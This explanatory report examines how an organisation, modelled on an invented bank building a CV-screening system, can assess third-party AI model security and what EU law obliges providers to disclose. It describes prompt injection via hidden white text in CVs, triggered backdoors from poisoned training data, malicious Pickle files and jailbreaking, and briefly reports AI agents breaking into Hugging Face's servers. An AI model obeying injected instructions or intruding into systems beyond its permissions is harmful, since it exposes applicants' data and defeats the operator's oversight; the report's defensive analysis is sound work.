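# Assessing the security of third-party general-purpose AI models, and what their providers must disclose

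## Who supplies the model, who builds on it, and what can go wrong

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Large language models, which take in text and produce text, are the best-known kind. A single one can translate a contract, write program code and sort job applications. Few organisations could afford to train such a model, so most obtain one from another company and build their own product or internal tool around it. They then have to find out whether the model is safe enough for that use.

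Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, regardless of how it reaches the market. The Act distinguishes the model from an AI system, which is built by adding components such as a mailbox, a screen or a database to a model. Guidance from the European Commission applies the same distinction to AI agents, which can take actions such as sending e-mail. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. The distinction matters for security because a manipulated answer that would only be embarrassing in a chat window could make an agent send a message to a stranger.

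### The chain from provider to user

A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Alibaba, is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that brings AI companies and civil society groups together, mapped the supply chain for models that anyone can download. It placed the suppliers of computing power and training data upstream of the provider. The downstream parties are the repositories and hosting services that distribute models, the adapters who train a model further or compress it, the developers who build applications, the platforms that distribute those applications, and the users. An adapter or a repository can change a model before it reaches a developer, and a hosting service can often see what its customers send.

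A downstream organisation is one that builds on or runs a model someone else made. The example used throughout is an invented European bank that wants a system that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and can send interview invitations. The bank is choosing between two models. Candidate A is a closed model. Its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay on someone else's servers, and the bank reaches it over the internet through a programming interface (API). Candidate B is an open-weight model, which the bank would download and run on its own machines.

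The bank takes on two legal roles whichever option it chooses. Under Article 3, supplying a system for an organisation's own use counts as putting it into service, so a bank that builds the CV system under its own name is the system's provider. It is specifically a downstream provider, because it integrates a model into the system. Once recruiters use the system in their work, the bank is also its deployer.

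### Three ways of obtaining a model

| | Provider's own API | Cloud reseller | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider keeps them | Reseller runs a copy; in some offers the provider still runs the model | Downstream organisation holds a copy and can alter it |
| Updates | Provider issues new versions and retires old ones | Provider makes the versions; the reseller offers them, sometimes on the provider's timetable | Downstream organisation decides when to replace its copy |
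| Filters on inputs and outputs | Provider, plus any the customer adds | Reseller or provider, plus any the customer adds | Downstream organisation, if it installs any |
| Logs | Provider keeps its own; the customer can keep a second set | Reseller or provider; the customer can keep a second set | Downstream organisation |
| Monitoring | Provider watches for misuse by customers; the customer watches for attacks on its system | Reseller or provider watches for misuse; the customer watches for attacks | Downstream organisation does all of it |

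A customer using the provider's own API sees only the text it sends and the text it gets back, and relies on the contract for everything else. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Customers can apply to have none of this retained, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw that arrangement for particular models and customers after written notice. A European customer that wants OpenAI to process and store its requests within Europe first needs approval for an arrangement of this kind. It also pays 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

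Arrangements vary most when a customer buys a model through a reseller, and the company that bills the customer may not be the one that handles the data. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says in *Data protection* that it copies each provider's software into accounts the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither logs nor prompts. Microsoft makes a similar promise for what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's. Microsoft hosts these models, filters their inputs and outputs, and monitors for abuse. Anthropic's Claude models work differently on the same Microsoft platform. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates even the version "Hosted on Azure", which runs on Microsoft's machines, and reviews content that its safety systems flag. Customers can choose global or US processing, but they cannot restrict processing to Europe. InfoQ (2026)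 repeated hearsay from an anonymous Reddit user that a big Dutch bank had barred Claude on this platform for such reasons.

Terms also vary by model and change from month to month. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists its most capable models, for which prompts and answers are kept for at least 30 days by default on every platform, including third-party clouds. The zero-retention option that Microsoft advertises for sensitive work with Claude therefore does not cover those models, except under a temporary arrangement for eligible customers. In June 2026, AWS required anyone using one of them, Claude Fable 5, to agree to share data with the model's provider. According to a later AWS page, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores all traffic to that model for up to 30 days and shares none of it with the provider. The later page is from the edition for AWS's European cloud, so the difference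 may reflect region as well as date. The bank would have to ask which terms apply to it and have them written into its contract.

Downloading the weights removes these questions but raises others. In a letter of July 2026, Microsoft and other companies argued that open weights let customers control their own data, adapt a model to their needs and run it where they like. The signatories have a commercial interest, but the description is fair. The drawback is that open-weight models often arrive as bare files, while closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring, according to a joint paper by Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes a middle option, in which a customer runs the weights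 on dedicated virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud and manages the infrastructure. Microsoft warns in the same document that it does not scan every model in the catalogue.

Companies that host models monitor them for misuse by customers. OpenAI keeps logs to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful uses, and AWS looks for breaches of its own terms or the model provider's. A CV with a hidden request to rank its author first would probably look like ordinary traffic to them, so the bank would have to catch it.

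### The failures, and how they would look in the CV system

The CV system is most obviously vulnerable to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its operator had given them. This can happen because the model receives the operator's instruction and the outside material as one input. In the bank's case, a CV contains a line of white text on a white page instructing the model to rank this applicant first and send an invitation, and the system sends it.

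Applicants already try this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting-software company hireEZ for text that a machine can extract but a human reader cannot see. Applicants had hidden text by, for example, matching its colour to the background or shrinking it to about one point. Roughly 1% of the CVs contained hidden text. More than 90% of the hidden passages were lists of skills or invented experience, meant to improve a match, and gave no instruction. This implies that fewer than about one CV in a thousand contained an instruction. If the bank received 50,000 applications a year, about 500 CVs would have hidden text and up to 50 would try to instruct the model. The count covers only what the researchers' detectors found, and it doesn't show how many attempts worked.

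Researchers define prompt injection differently. Zhang and colleagues count hidden skill lists as prompt injection. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also includes subtle self-promotion that adds no qualification but aims to sway the model. Here the term covers only instructions. Applicants used invisible keywords against simple keyword-matching software before language models were used in recruitment. Such keywords can still distort a ranking, but they do not take control of a system that can send e-mail.

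*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by where the command comes from. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tells the model directly to get around its safety restrictions, whereas an injected command is inside the data. A recruiter at the bank would be jailbreaking the model if they typed an elaborate made-up story that got it to guess each applicant's religion, despite its instructions not to.

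Some flaws are in the model before the bank gets it. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data, which means slipping examples into the material the model learns from. Researchers have done this to a published open-weight model with modest resources. In the CV system, a backdoor could send every CV containing a certain odd phrase to the top of the list. The system would still rank all other CVs sensibly, so a trial with ordinary CVs would not reveal the problem. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for example by making the model mark down every graduate of one university.

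A malicious model file is a simpler threat, an ordinary software attack delivered through a model. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when someone opens the file. If the bank's engineer loads a malicious file that appears to be candidate B, its code could copy the applicant database before the model ranks anyone. The bank doesn't open a model file to use candidate A, but whoever hosts that model does.

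Leakage means that data sent to the model reaches someone who should not have it. An applicant's address and salary history might be stored in a provider's log, where a reviewer or an intruder could read them. Running candidate B in-house keeps the data out of a provider's log, but an injected instruction could still make either model put one applicant's details into an e-mail to another.

Unannounced changes are mainly a risk of hosted models, because the party that runs the model can alter it, or the filters around it, without changing its name. The bank's only sign of a change might be that a CV that scored well in May scored badly in June, and it could miss that. Announced changes are easier to manage. Anthropic publishes a timetable for retiring its models, and Claude on Microsoft's platform follows it.

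The simplest failure is loss of service, in which the model stops answering and the bank's applications pile up unread. Suppliers can cause this deliberately. AWS, for example, may suspend a customer that breaks its terms or fails to answer its enquiries. The cause can also lie outside the contract. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to comply. A bank that had built on either of them would have had no say and no notice, whereas a model whose weights were already on the bank's own servers would have kept running.

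### Two other things that providers call security

The failures above all involve someone turning the model, or the way it is delivered, against the organisation that uses it. Providers also use "security" to mean protecting their weights from theft, which protects their property and keeps a powerful model away from people who would strip its safeguards. This is secondary for the bank. Candidate B's weights are already public, so theft is not a concern. A stolen copy of candidate A would let an attacker practise attacks, but a model whose weights are safe from theft may still follow instructions hidden in white text in a CV.

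Much of what providers write about safety concerns misuse, meaning harm that users do to others with a model's help. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is typical in tracking capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. A good result there means that the model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon, but the bank can learn very little from it about recruitment, including how often a planted instruction succeeds. The two subjects do overlap in places. A filter against misuse may also block some attacks on the bank, and the order of June 2026, which cited national security, also took the models away from customers with harmless uses.

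### What the bank cannot see

The bank will answer to its applicants and regulators for the CV system, whichever model it picks. It can send candidate A as many test CVs as it likes and study the rankings, but it cannot inspect the model's weights or training data. It also knows only as much about the provider's own tests as the provider chooses or is obliged to disclose. *Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers to give some information to those building on their models, but it exempts certain open-source models, possibly including candidate B.

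Candidate B is less transparent than it looks, because although the bank would hold all its weights, perhaps billions of numbers, nobody can tell from them what the model learned or from whom. Help Net Security reports that researchers at F5 Labs, the research arm of a network-security company, made this point about Chinese open-weight models. They said that in most cases the developers do not disclose the training data, nothing guarantees the integrity of the training process, and someone may have trained in particular behaviour for their own reasons. The same is true of any other open-weight model whose maker keeps its training records private.

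## Deciding how much to check, and what organisations do now

No organisation can fully investigate every tool it buys. Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on components outside their direct control, including third-party models. This makes it harder to establish where a component came from and who is accountable for it. A bank might use dozens of such components. A tool that translates the canteen menu needs less scrutiny than one that sorts job applicants, so the bank should decide how thoroughly to check each component before it approaches any supplier. Otherwise, it will tend to ask for whatever evidence the supplier already has.

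### Four questions and three tiers

The bank can set the depth of its assessment with four questions, and it needs nothing from a provider to answer them.

1. What does the system read? The bank mainly needs to know whether outsiders can write any of it, because a prompt injection has to arrive in something the model reads.
2. What can the system do without a person's approval? Sending a message, paying a bill, deleting a file and changing a record all count. Drafting text for someone to read does not.
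3. Whose data does the system hold, or could it reach? Personal data and business secrets count, even if they sit in a database that the system can open but normally has no reason to.
4. What would a failure cost? The bank should take the worst failure it finds plausible, put a rough figure on it, and ask whether it could undo the damage.

The answers put the system in one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | Evidence the bank needs before use |
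|---|---|---|
| 1 (light) | Outsiders write nothing the system reads, it takes no action without approval, it reaches no sensitive data, and the bank could easily undo a failure | The provider's published terms and documentation, the origin of any downloaded file, and a short trial on the real task |
| 2 (standard) | Everything between tiers 1 and 3 | All of the above, plus the provider's written answers on data handling and updates, proof that the model is the intended version, and attack tests on the finished system |
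| 3 (full) | The system acts without approval, and the bank could not easily undo a failure | All of the above, plus attack tests with every tool connected, repeated after each change; evidence from someone other than the provider; control over updates, by contract or by holding the weights; and a rehearsed way to switch the system off |

The top tier depends on a combination of answers because human approval and reversibility can partly substitute for each other. A person who checks every action may catch a bad one, and if the bank can easily undo an action, it can catch the mistake later. A system with neither protection has to get things right the first time, so the bank needs much stronger evidence that it will. The other two answers help decide which checks come first. The bank would start with injection tests if the system reads outside text, and with a close reading of the provider's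 terms on storage and access if it handles sensitive data.

These tiers are a working method, not an official standard, and another bank could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* similarly places the company's own models in risk categories using three criteria, including a model's intended capabilities and where it will run.

Permissions need particular care because they tend to grow. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that, without strong governance, AI agents can accumulate excessive privileges. The bank should therefore list every account and permission the system will hold, and answer the four questions again whenever someone adds one.

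If the bank cannot get the evidence a tier requires, it should record the gap and either add a compensating control (a safeguard of its own, in place of one it cannot verify in the model) or remove permissions until the system falls into a lower tier.

### The CV system with and without its mailbox

The planned CV system belongs in tier 3 because it raises concerns on all four questions. It reads documents written by strangers, sends invitations without human approval, and holds applicants' addresses and salary histories. Its worst plausible failure is probably an e-mail that gives one applicant's details to another, which can't be undone.

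The hireEZ figures from Zhang and colleagues implied that up to 50 of the bank's 50,000 yearly CVs would contain an instruction to the model. If one in ten of these instructions worked, up to five applicants a year would get an interview because of them. The one-in-ten rate is made up for illustration, and the bank would have to measure the real one.

If the bank removed the system's access to the mailbox, the system would only rank applicants, and a recruiter would send the invitations. The same five CVs might still reach the top of the list, but a recruiter would read them before inviting anyone. An instruction to e-mail someone's details would fail because the system could not send e-mail. The system would no longer act without approval, so it would drop to tier 2, and the bank would no longer need the outside evidence or the full round of attack tests after every change.

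The bank has to remove the model's permission to send e-mail. Telling the model not to send e-mail achieves little, because an injection works by overriding the operator's instructions. When an outcome must be correct every time, the consultancy PwC recommends passing an agent's work through a control that the agent cannot influence, such as a review or an approval workflow (Help Net Security, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, 2026).

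If recruiters read only the top 200 CVs, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 49,800 applicants without anyone's approval. The bank can justify the lower tier only if the ranking just sets the reading order and a person looks at each application before rejecting it. At two minutes per CV, this would take about 1,670 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. The bank may decide that this costs more than a tier 3 assessment and accept the higher tier.

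Removing the mailbox would not reduce the bank's legal duties, because the AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use whether or not the system sends anything. The choice between the two candidate models does not affect the tier either, because all four questions are about the system and its use. However, the choice does affect how much of the evidence and protection the bank has to produce itself.

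### The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance on open-weight models

Microsoft and Nvidia published a joint paper on that extra work in October 2026. According to Help Net Security, the companies write that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", because risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Michael Scovetta, who works on security assurance at Microsoft, advises enterprises to establish first what they are using a model for and what could go wrong, and then what evidence and controls they need. The four questions follow the same order.

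Microsoft and Nvidia sort the risks into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. They divide these into 30 narrower types. In the CV system, a planted instruction would presumably come under cybersecurity and a leaked address under data protection. An insulting invitation letter would be a content failure. If recruiters stopped reading CVs because the ranking usually looked right, the problem would be one of human and AI interaction. A model that marked down the graduates of one university would be biased. A list like this helps in judging what harm a failure could do, because a security team working alone might think only of intruders and leaks.

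Microsoft and Nvidia also recommend that an enterprise running the weights itself filter the model's inputs, moderate its outputs, restrict who can use it, limit the rate of requests, and have people oversee it. They favour these controls around the model because the bank can change a filter quickly, while retraining a model and redistributing its weights may lag behind a new attack. After deployment, someone also has to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities, new misuse techniques and model variants, and changes to the repositories that distribute the model. The bank would need to assign this work to someone if it chose candidate B, whereas candidate A's provider would do part of it.

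Losing a provider's safeguards is sometimes an advantage. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models. Their guardrails misclassified these attempts as an attack and blocked them, so the company used open-weight models instead. The bank is unlikely to need to reverse-engineer malicious code to rank CVs, so a provider's filters would probably help more than they hinder for this use.

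The companies' firmest advice is to "establish provenance before behavior", that is, to check where a model came from before testing what it does. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. Candidate B could therefore rank a set of trial CVs well and still be an altered copy. Microsoft and Nvidia advise checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file received matches the one originally published. If a model has no signature, they advise the enterprise to record its integrity as an open risk. In the tiers above, a missing signature leaves a gap in the evidence for both tier 2 and tier 3.

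Nvidia and Microsoft both profit when enterprises run open-weight models. Nvidia makes the chips, and it expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Microsoft rents out machines to run the models on. Both also signed the July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News. They therefore have good reason to present the risks as manageable with the right tools. The paper's central warning, that open weights leave the customer with more work, deserves more trust because it does not help to sell the models.

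The companies' list of risks may also shape how buyers compare models. Nvidia has released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing and retraining models, developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the same list into its Safety Index, a leaderboard that ranks open-weight and closed models on how they handle both harmful and legitimate requests. The bank could use such a ranking to narrow its choice, but the ranking cannot reflect the bank's mailbox or its recruiters. Most of the bank's four questions concern the systems and applications built around a model, which Microsoft and Nvidia plan to cover in later papers.

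### What official guidance adds

NIST, the US standards agency, starts from the organisation rather than the model. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, and the draft suggests a priority for each, with 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for foundational (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*). The part on governance includes roles, policy, oversight and supply chain risk.

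The bank could use both documents, though they suit different staff. NIST's draft could help a head of security notice that nobody is responsible for AI suppliers, which would probably be missed with a list of model risks. An engineer about to load candidate B would get more from Microsoft and Nvidia, who give specific advice about unsigned files. NIST's priorities rank outcomes across a whole organisation, so the bank would still need its own tiers to decide that the CV system deserves more attention than the menu translator.

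Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to consider first whether AI is the right way to meet a need. Its 2023 guidelines, summarised in ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security*, put this before the choice between training a model, using an existing one and working with an external provider. The bank would therefore start by asking whether an ordinary database search for qualifications would be enough. The search would rank applicants less well, but nobody could manipulate it with written instructions.

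Once the bank has chosen AI, it needs a complete list of the system's parts. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its partners name six: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The agencies intend their list of risks to help buyers decide what to ask and require of vendors. A buyer who asks only about the model would miss, for instance, the company that hosts it.

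Official advice on where to concentrate effort does not always suit a case like the CV system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends doing due diligence on vendors, setting out shared responsibilities in contracts, and prioritising the components or vendors responsible for critical cyber security functions. The CV system performs no security function, so it would rank low by that last test alone, although it could leak thousands of people's details. It ranks higher under the four questions because they cover what the system reads and what it can do.

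*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, from Ireland's NCSC, may be the most practical example of how to keep records. It provides a set of controls for individual projects, so that public bodies can assess, document and track their security work in one place. The bank is not a public body, but it could copy the format.

Government agencies do not sell models, so their guidance is less open to suspicion than Microsoft's or Nvidia's. Industry is still involved, though. The front matter of the NCSC guidelines lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside universities and research institutes.

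### How organisations check AI tools in practice

The World Economic Forum surveyed respondents on whether their organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. In the survey's 2026 edition, 64% said yes, up from 37% in the 2025 edition. Of all respondents in 2026, 40% said their organisations review the tools periodically and 24% said they assess them once.

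The two figures come from different groups of respondents. For the 2026 figure, the World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries between 25 August and 1 October 2025, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on 321 qualified respondents, surveyed in September and October 2024. Two random samples of these sizes would rarely differ by more than about six percentage points by chance, so chance alone does not explain a 27-point rise. A change in who chose to respond could explain some of it.

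More seriously, a yes reveals little about the check itself. A bank that spent weeks testing every system with simulated attacks before launch would answer yes, and so would one whose purchasing department sent each supplier the same form and filed the reply. Readers cannot tell from the answer how many tools go through the process, whether anyone examines the model inside the tool, or whether a bad result has ever stopped a deployment. Respondents were also describing their own organisations, and a security chief may be reluctant to answer no because it means admitting to a failing. Even if the check is thorough, an organisation that assesses a hosted model only once could miss any change the provider makes afterwards.

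Other surveys suggest that having a process does not make organisations feel ready. In mid-2026 PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Half of the security and technology executives placed attacks on AI systems among their five biggest gaps in preparedness, more than chose any other threat, according to Help Net Security. Only about half of companies had classified their data by sensitivity, and a company that has not done so will struggle to say whose data an AI system can reach. PwC sells advice on these matters and benefits when executives feel unprepared, but the data classification figure is based on what companies say they have done, so it depends less on how executives feel.

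Fewer than a quarter of the leaders in PwC's survey would allow AI agents to contain and fix cyberattacks without human approval, even though waiting for approval can be harmful during an attack. Presumably, then, few would object to having a person approve interview invitations.

Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a smaller survey from 2026, in which more than 300 security professionals told him and Sounil Yu which parts of an AI system their organisations protect. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. The parts least likely to have dedicated controls were those that turn a model into an agent: the software connecting it to tools, the data flowing through it, and the credentials it acts with. Respondents also named the data and the credentials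 most often as their main worries. In the CV system, these are the applicants' CVs and the mailbox password, which were the main reasons for placing it in tier 3.

Zeltser also found that responsibility for AI security was often unclear. The head of security or a central security team was primarily accountable in fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said that several leaders shared accountability, with none primarily responsible, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not decided who was accountable. So in about a quarter of the organisations, no single person or team would clearly have the authority to stop a deployment. The respondents volunteered for a survey about AI security, so organisations that pay less attention to it may well do worse.

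All of these figures are self-reported. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested something closer to behaviour: how developers react to the code that opens a model file. Its survey was small, with about 62 participants, of whom 53 had loaded or shared models before. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running four short scripts, written for two common machine-learning libraries, Keras and PyTorch. Both libraries have a setting meant to make loading a file safer. The presence of such security features affected how safe people felt, and the differences were unlikely to be due to chance. But comfort ratings measure only how people feel, so they cannot establish whether a developer would check what the setting blocks.

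Developers' code suggests weaker security practices than the executives' answers do. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced models with security weaknesses into the software that uses them, and found more than 21,000 places in over 5,000 code repositories where developers had used such models despite public security advisories. It then examined the recurring ways developers had built these models into their programs, and found none that removed dangerous content from the model file or verified its origin cryptographically. Developers relied on permissive default settings or deliberately bypassed the available safeguards.

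This doesn't contradict the 64%. The researchers started with vulnerable models, so they were likely to find careless users, and their counts don't measure the share of all developers who skip these checks. A company's security team may also have inspected a file before any developer used it, without leaving a trace in the code. But a company can easily have a formal process for assessing AI tools and still have an engineer who downloads a model and loads it with the default settings. The bank can find out whether its own engineers do this by searching its code for every line that loads a model and looking for an earlier check on the file.

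## What EU law requires providers to tell those who build on their models

The bank can search its own code without help, but it needs the provider's cooperation to find out how a model was trained and tested. The EU AI Act obliges most providers to share some of what they know. The Act is precise about ordinary facts such as the licence and the maximum input length, but its wording on anything that might cover resistance to attack is so general that a provider and a customer could read it in opposite ways.

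### The duty to inform builders

Article 53(1) requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The bank's claim to information rests on point (b). In the European Commission's consolidated text, it requires the model's provider to prepare documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to system providers who "intend to integrate" the model. Because an intention is enough, the bank can ask the providers of both candidate models before choosing between them. But the duty is owed only to companies that provide AI systems. If the bank bought a finished CV system from a software vendor, the model's provider would owe the documentation to the vendor, and the bank would have to get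 it from the vendor.

Under point (b), this documentation must give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. These requirements do not override the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, so a provider has grounds to withhold some information.

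The duty may not apply to very small models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic calculations in training) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that much computation. The figure is only indicative. Candidate B would almost certainly exceed it, but a small model built solely to match CVs to vacancies might not, in which case Article 53 would not require its maker to give the bank any information.

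### The eleven items of Annex XII

The European Commission's published version of *Annex XII* contains eleven items. The right-hand column below is an assessment of what each item would contribute to a security review of the CV system.

| What the provider must describe | Use in the bank's security assessment |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of system the model can go into | Some. A provider that advises against recruitment, or against systems that act alone, is giving an early warning |
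| Acceptable use policies | Some. Breaking them could cost the bank its access |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Some. The date affects which legal deadline applies, and the methods point to the official sources |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | High. An injected instruction does its damage through connections such as the mailbox |
| Versions of related software | High. The bank can look up known vulnerabilities in those versions |
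| Architecture and number of parameters | Little |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Some. A model that reads images could also read an instruction hidden in a scanned CV |
| Licence | Little directly, but it helps decide whether the provider owes any of this |
| Technical means needed for integration, such as instructions and tools | High, if the instructions explain how to set the model up securely |
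| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Some. The bank can work out when a long CV would exceed the limit |
| Data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, origin and curation | Some. It gives a rough idea of the exposure to poisoned data but cannot rule out a backdoor |

None of the eleven items covers security test results, known vulnerabilities or past incidents. The bank could therefore receive all the information in Annex XII and still not know whether a line of white text in a CV takes over the model once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. Three of the items, those on outside hardware and software, software versions and training data, are required only "where applicable", which gives the provider some further discretion over what to disclose.

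The list is a minimum. Article 53(6) allows the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act (secondary legislation that it adopts itself) as the technology develops. It could, for example, add a summary of attack tests to the list.

### What the Model Documentation Form sends to whom

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may use to show that they comply, sets out the legal requirements as a form. Each field is marked for up to three recipients: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises model providers), the national authorities, and downstream providers such as the bank. Downstream providers should receive the items marked for them without having to ask. The authorities receive theirs only on request, and only the items they strictly need.

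The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* assigns the fields that bear most on security as follows.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models from which the provider made this one, if any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure | Range | Range |
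| Required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Main steps of training, and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data curation methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected its data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect biases in the data | Yes | Yes | No |

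The "model authenticity" field holds evidence that the model is genuine and of where it came from. For a model that customers download, the suggested evidence is a secure hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. For a hosted model, it is the address of the service. The bank would want the hash before loading candidate B, but the form marks this evidence for the authorities only, and even they get it only "where available". The same crosses appear in the copy of the form attached to the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Both copies come from websites other than the Commission's, so a bank relying on this point in a dispute should check the Commission's own fillable version.

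The restriction does not obviously protect anything. A hash reveals nothing about how a model works, and its purpose is to let recipients check the file they received. The form does not stop providers from publishing hashes, and the Code encourages signatories to consider making their documentation public.

For recruitment, the bank would have good reason to ask how the provider looked for bias in its training data, but the form marks that answer for the authorities only. The bank gets tick boxes showing the sources of the data, such as web crawling, user data or publicly available datasets, and a description of how the provider cleaned and prepared it. The form recommends 300 words for that description. A tick beside web crawling confirms that outsiders could have planted material in the training data, but that is true of most large language models.

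The field on earlier models is useful because a backdoor could survive further training. If the provider made candidate B by training somebody else's model further, the bank would have two models to investigate.

The form has no field for reporting security test results, known vulnerabilities or incidents to any recipient. This is surprising where the recipients are authorities, because Article 53(1)(a) expressly requires the technical documentation kept for them to include the results of the model's evaluation. The Code's separate chapter on safety and security covers the additional documentation for the most capable models.

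The form gives downstream providers less detail than the Act on one point. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" among the facts they must receive, but the form gives them only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. The difference hardly affects security, but it suggests that the Code was drafted with a narrow reading of what customers are entitled to. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

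Providers can also stay outside the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A provider outside the Code must still comply with Article 53 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. If candidate A's provider signed the Transparency chapter, the bank can also hold it to that chapter's promises, which include naming a public contact for information requests, updating the documentation when a new version of the model changes the facts, and keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. The bank should still save its own copy on the day it decides, because it may later have to show what it relied on.

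### Whether the duty reaches adversarial test results

In adversarial testing, people or programs attack a model to find out which attacks work. The results often include an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Annex XII does not require a provider to give the bank these results, but Article 53(1)(b) might, because it more broadly requires the provider to help the bank understand the model well and comply with the law.

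The bank can reasonably argue that it does. A model that obeys instructions hidden in a CV has a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, and a customer who doesn't know how often this happens can't claim to understand the model well. The structure of the provision also supports the bank, because it joins the broad standard to the Annex XII list with an "and" and calls the list a minimum. If handing over the eleven items were always enough, the broad standard would add nothing.

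The bank's own obligations support the same reading. Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The bank can test how candidate A handles such inputs by feeding it thousands of doctored CVs. It has no comparable way to test for poisoning, because it can't see the training data and doesn't know the trigger of any backdoor. If the provider refuses to describe what it did to find poisoned data, the bank will struggle to show that it met this part of Article 15.

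The European Commission's *How are general purpose AI models regulated* (2025) describes the purpose of the duty similarly, explaining that a company building on a model needs all the information necessary to make its system secure and compliant. Signatories of the Code also promise to provide additional information on request, normally within 14 days, when a downstream provider needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. They would not need to promise this if the form always contained everything a customer was entitled to.

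A provider's lawyer would argue that the provider does not have to give downstream providers details of the model's testing process or evaluation results. Article 53(1)(a) expressly includes both in the documentation for the authorities, but point (b), which covers documentation for downstream providers, mentions neither. Legislators presumably left them out deliberately. The Commission's FAQ also describes the documentation for downstream providers by going through the subjects of Annex XII, and it does not add test results.

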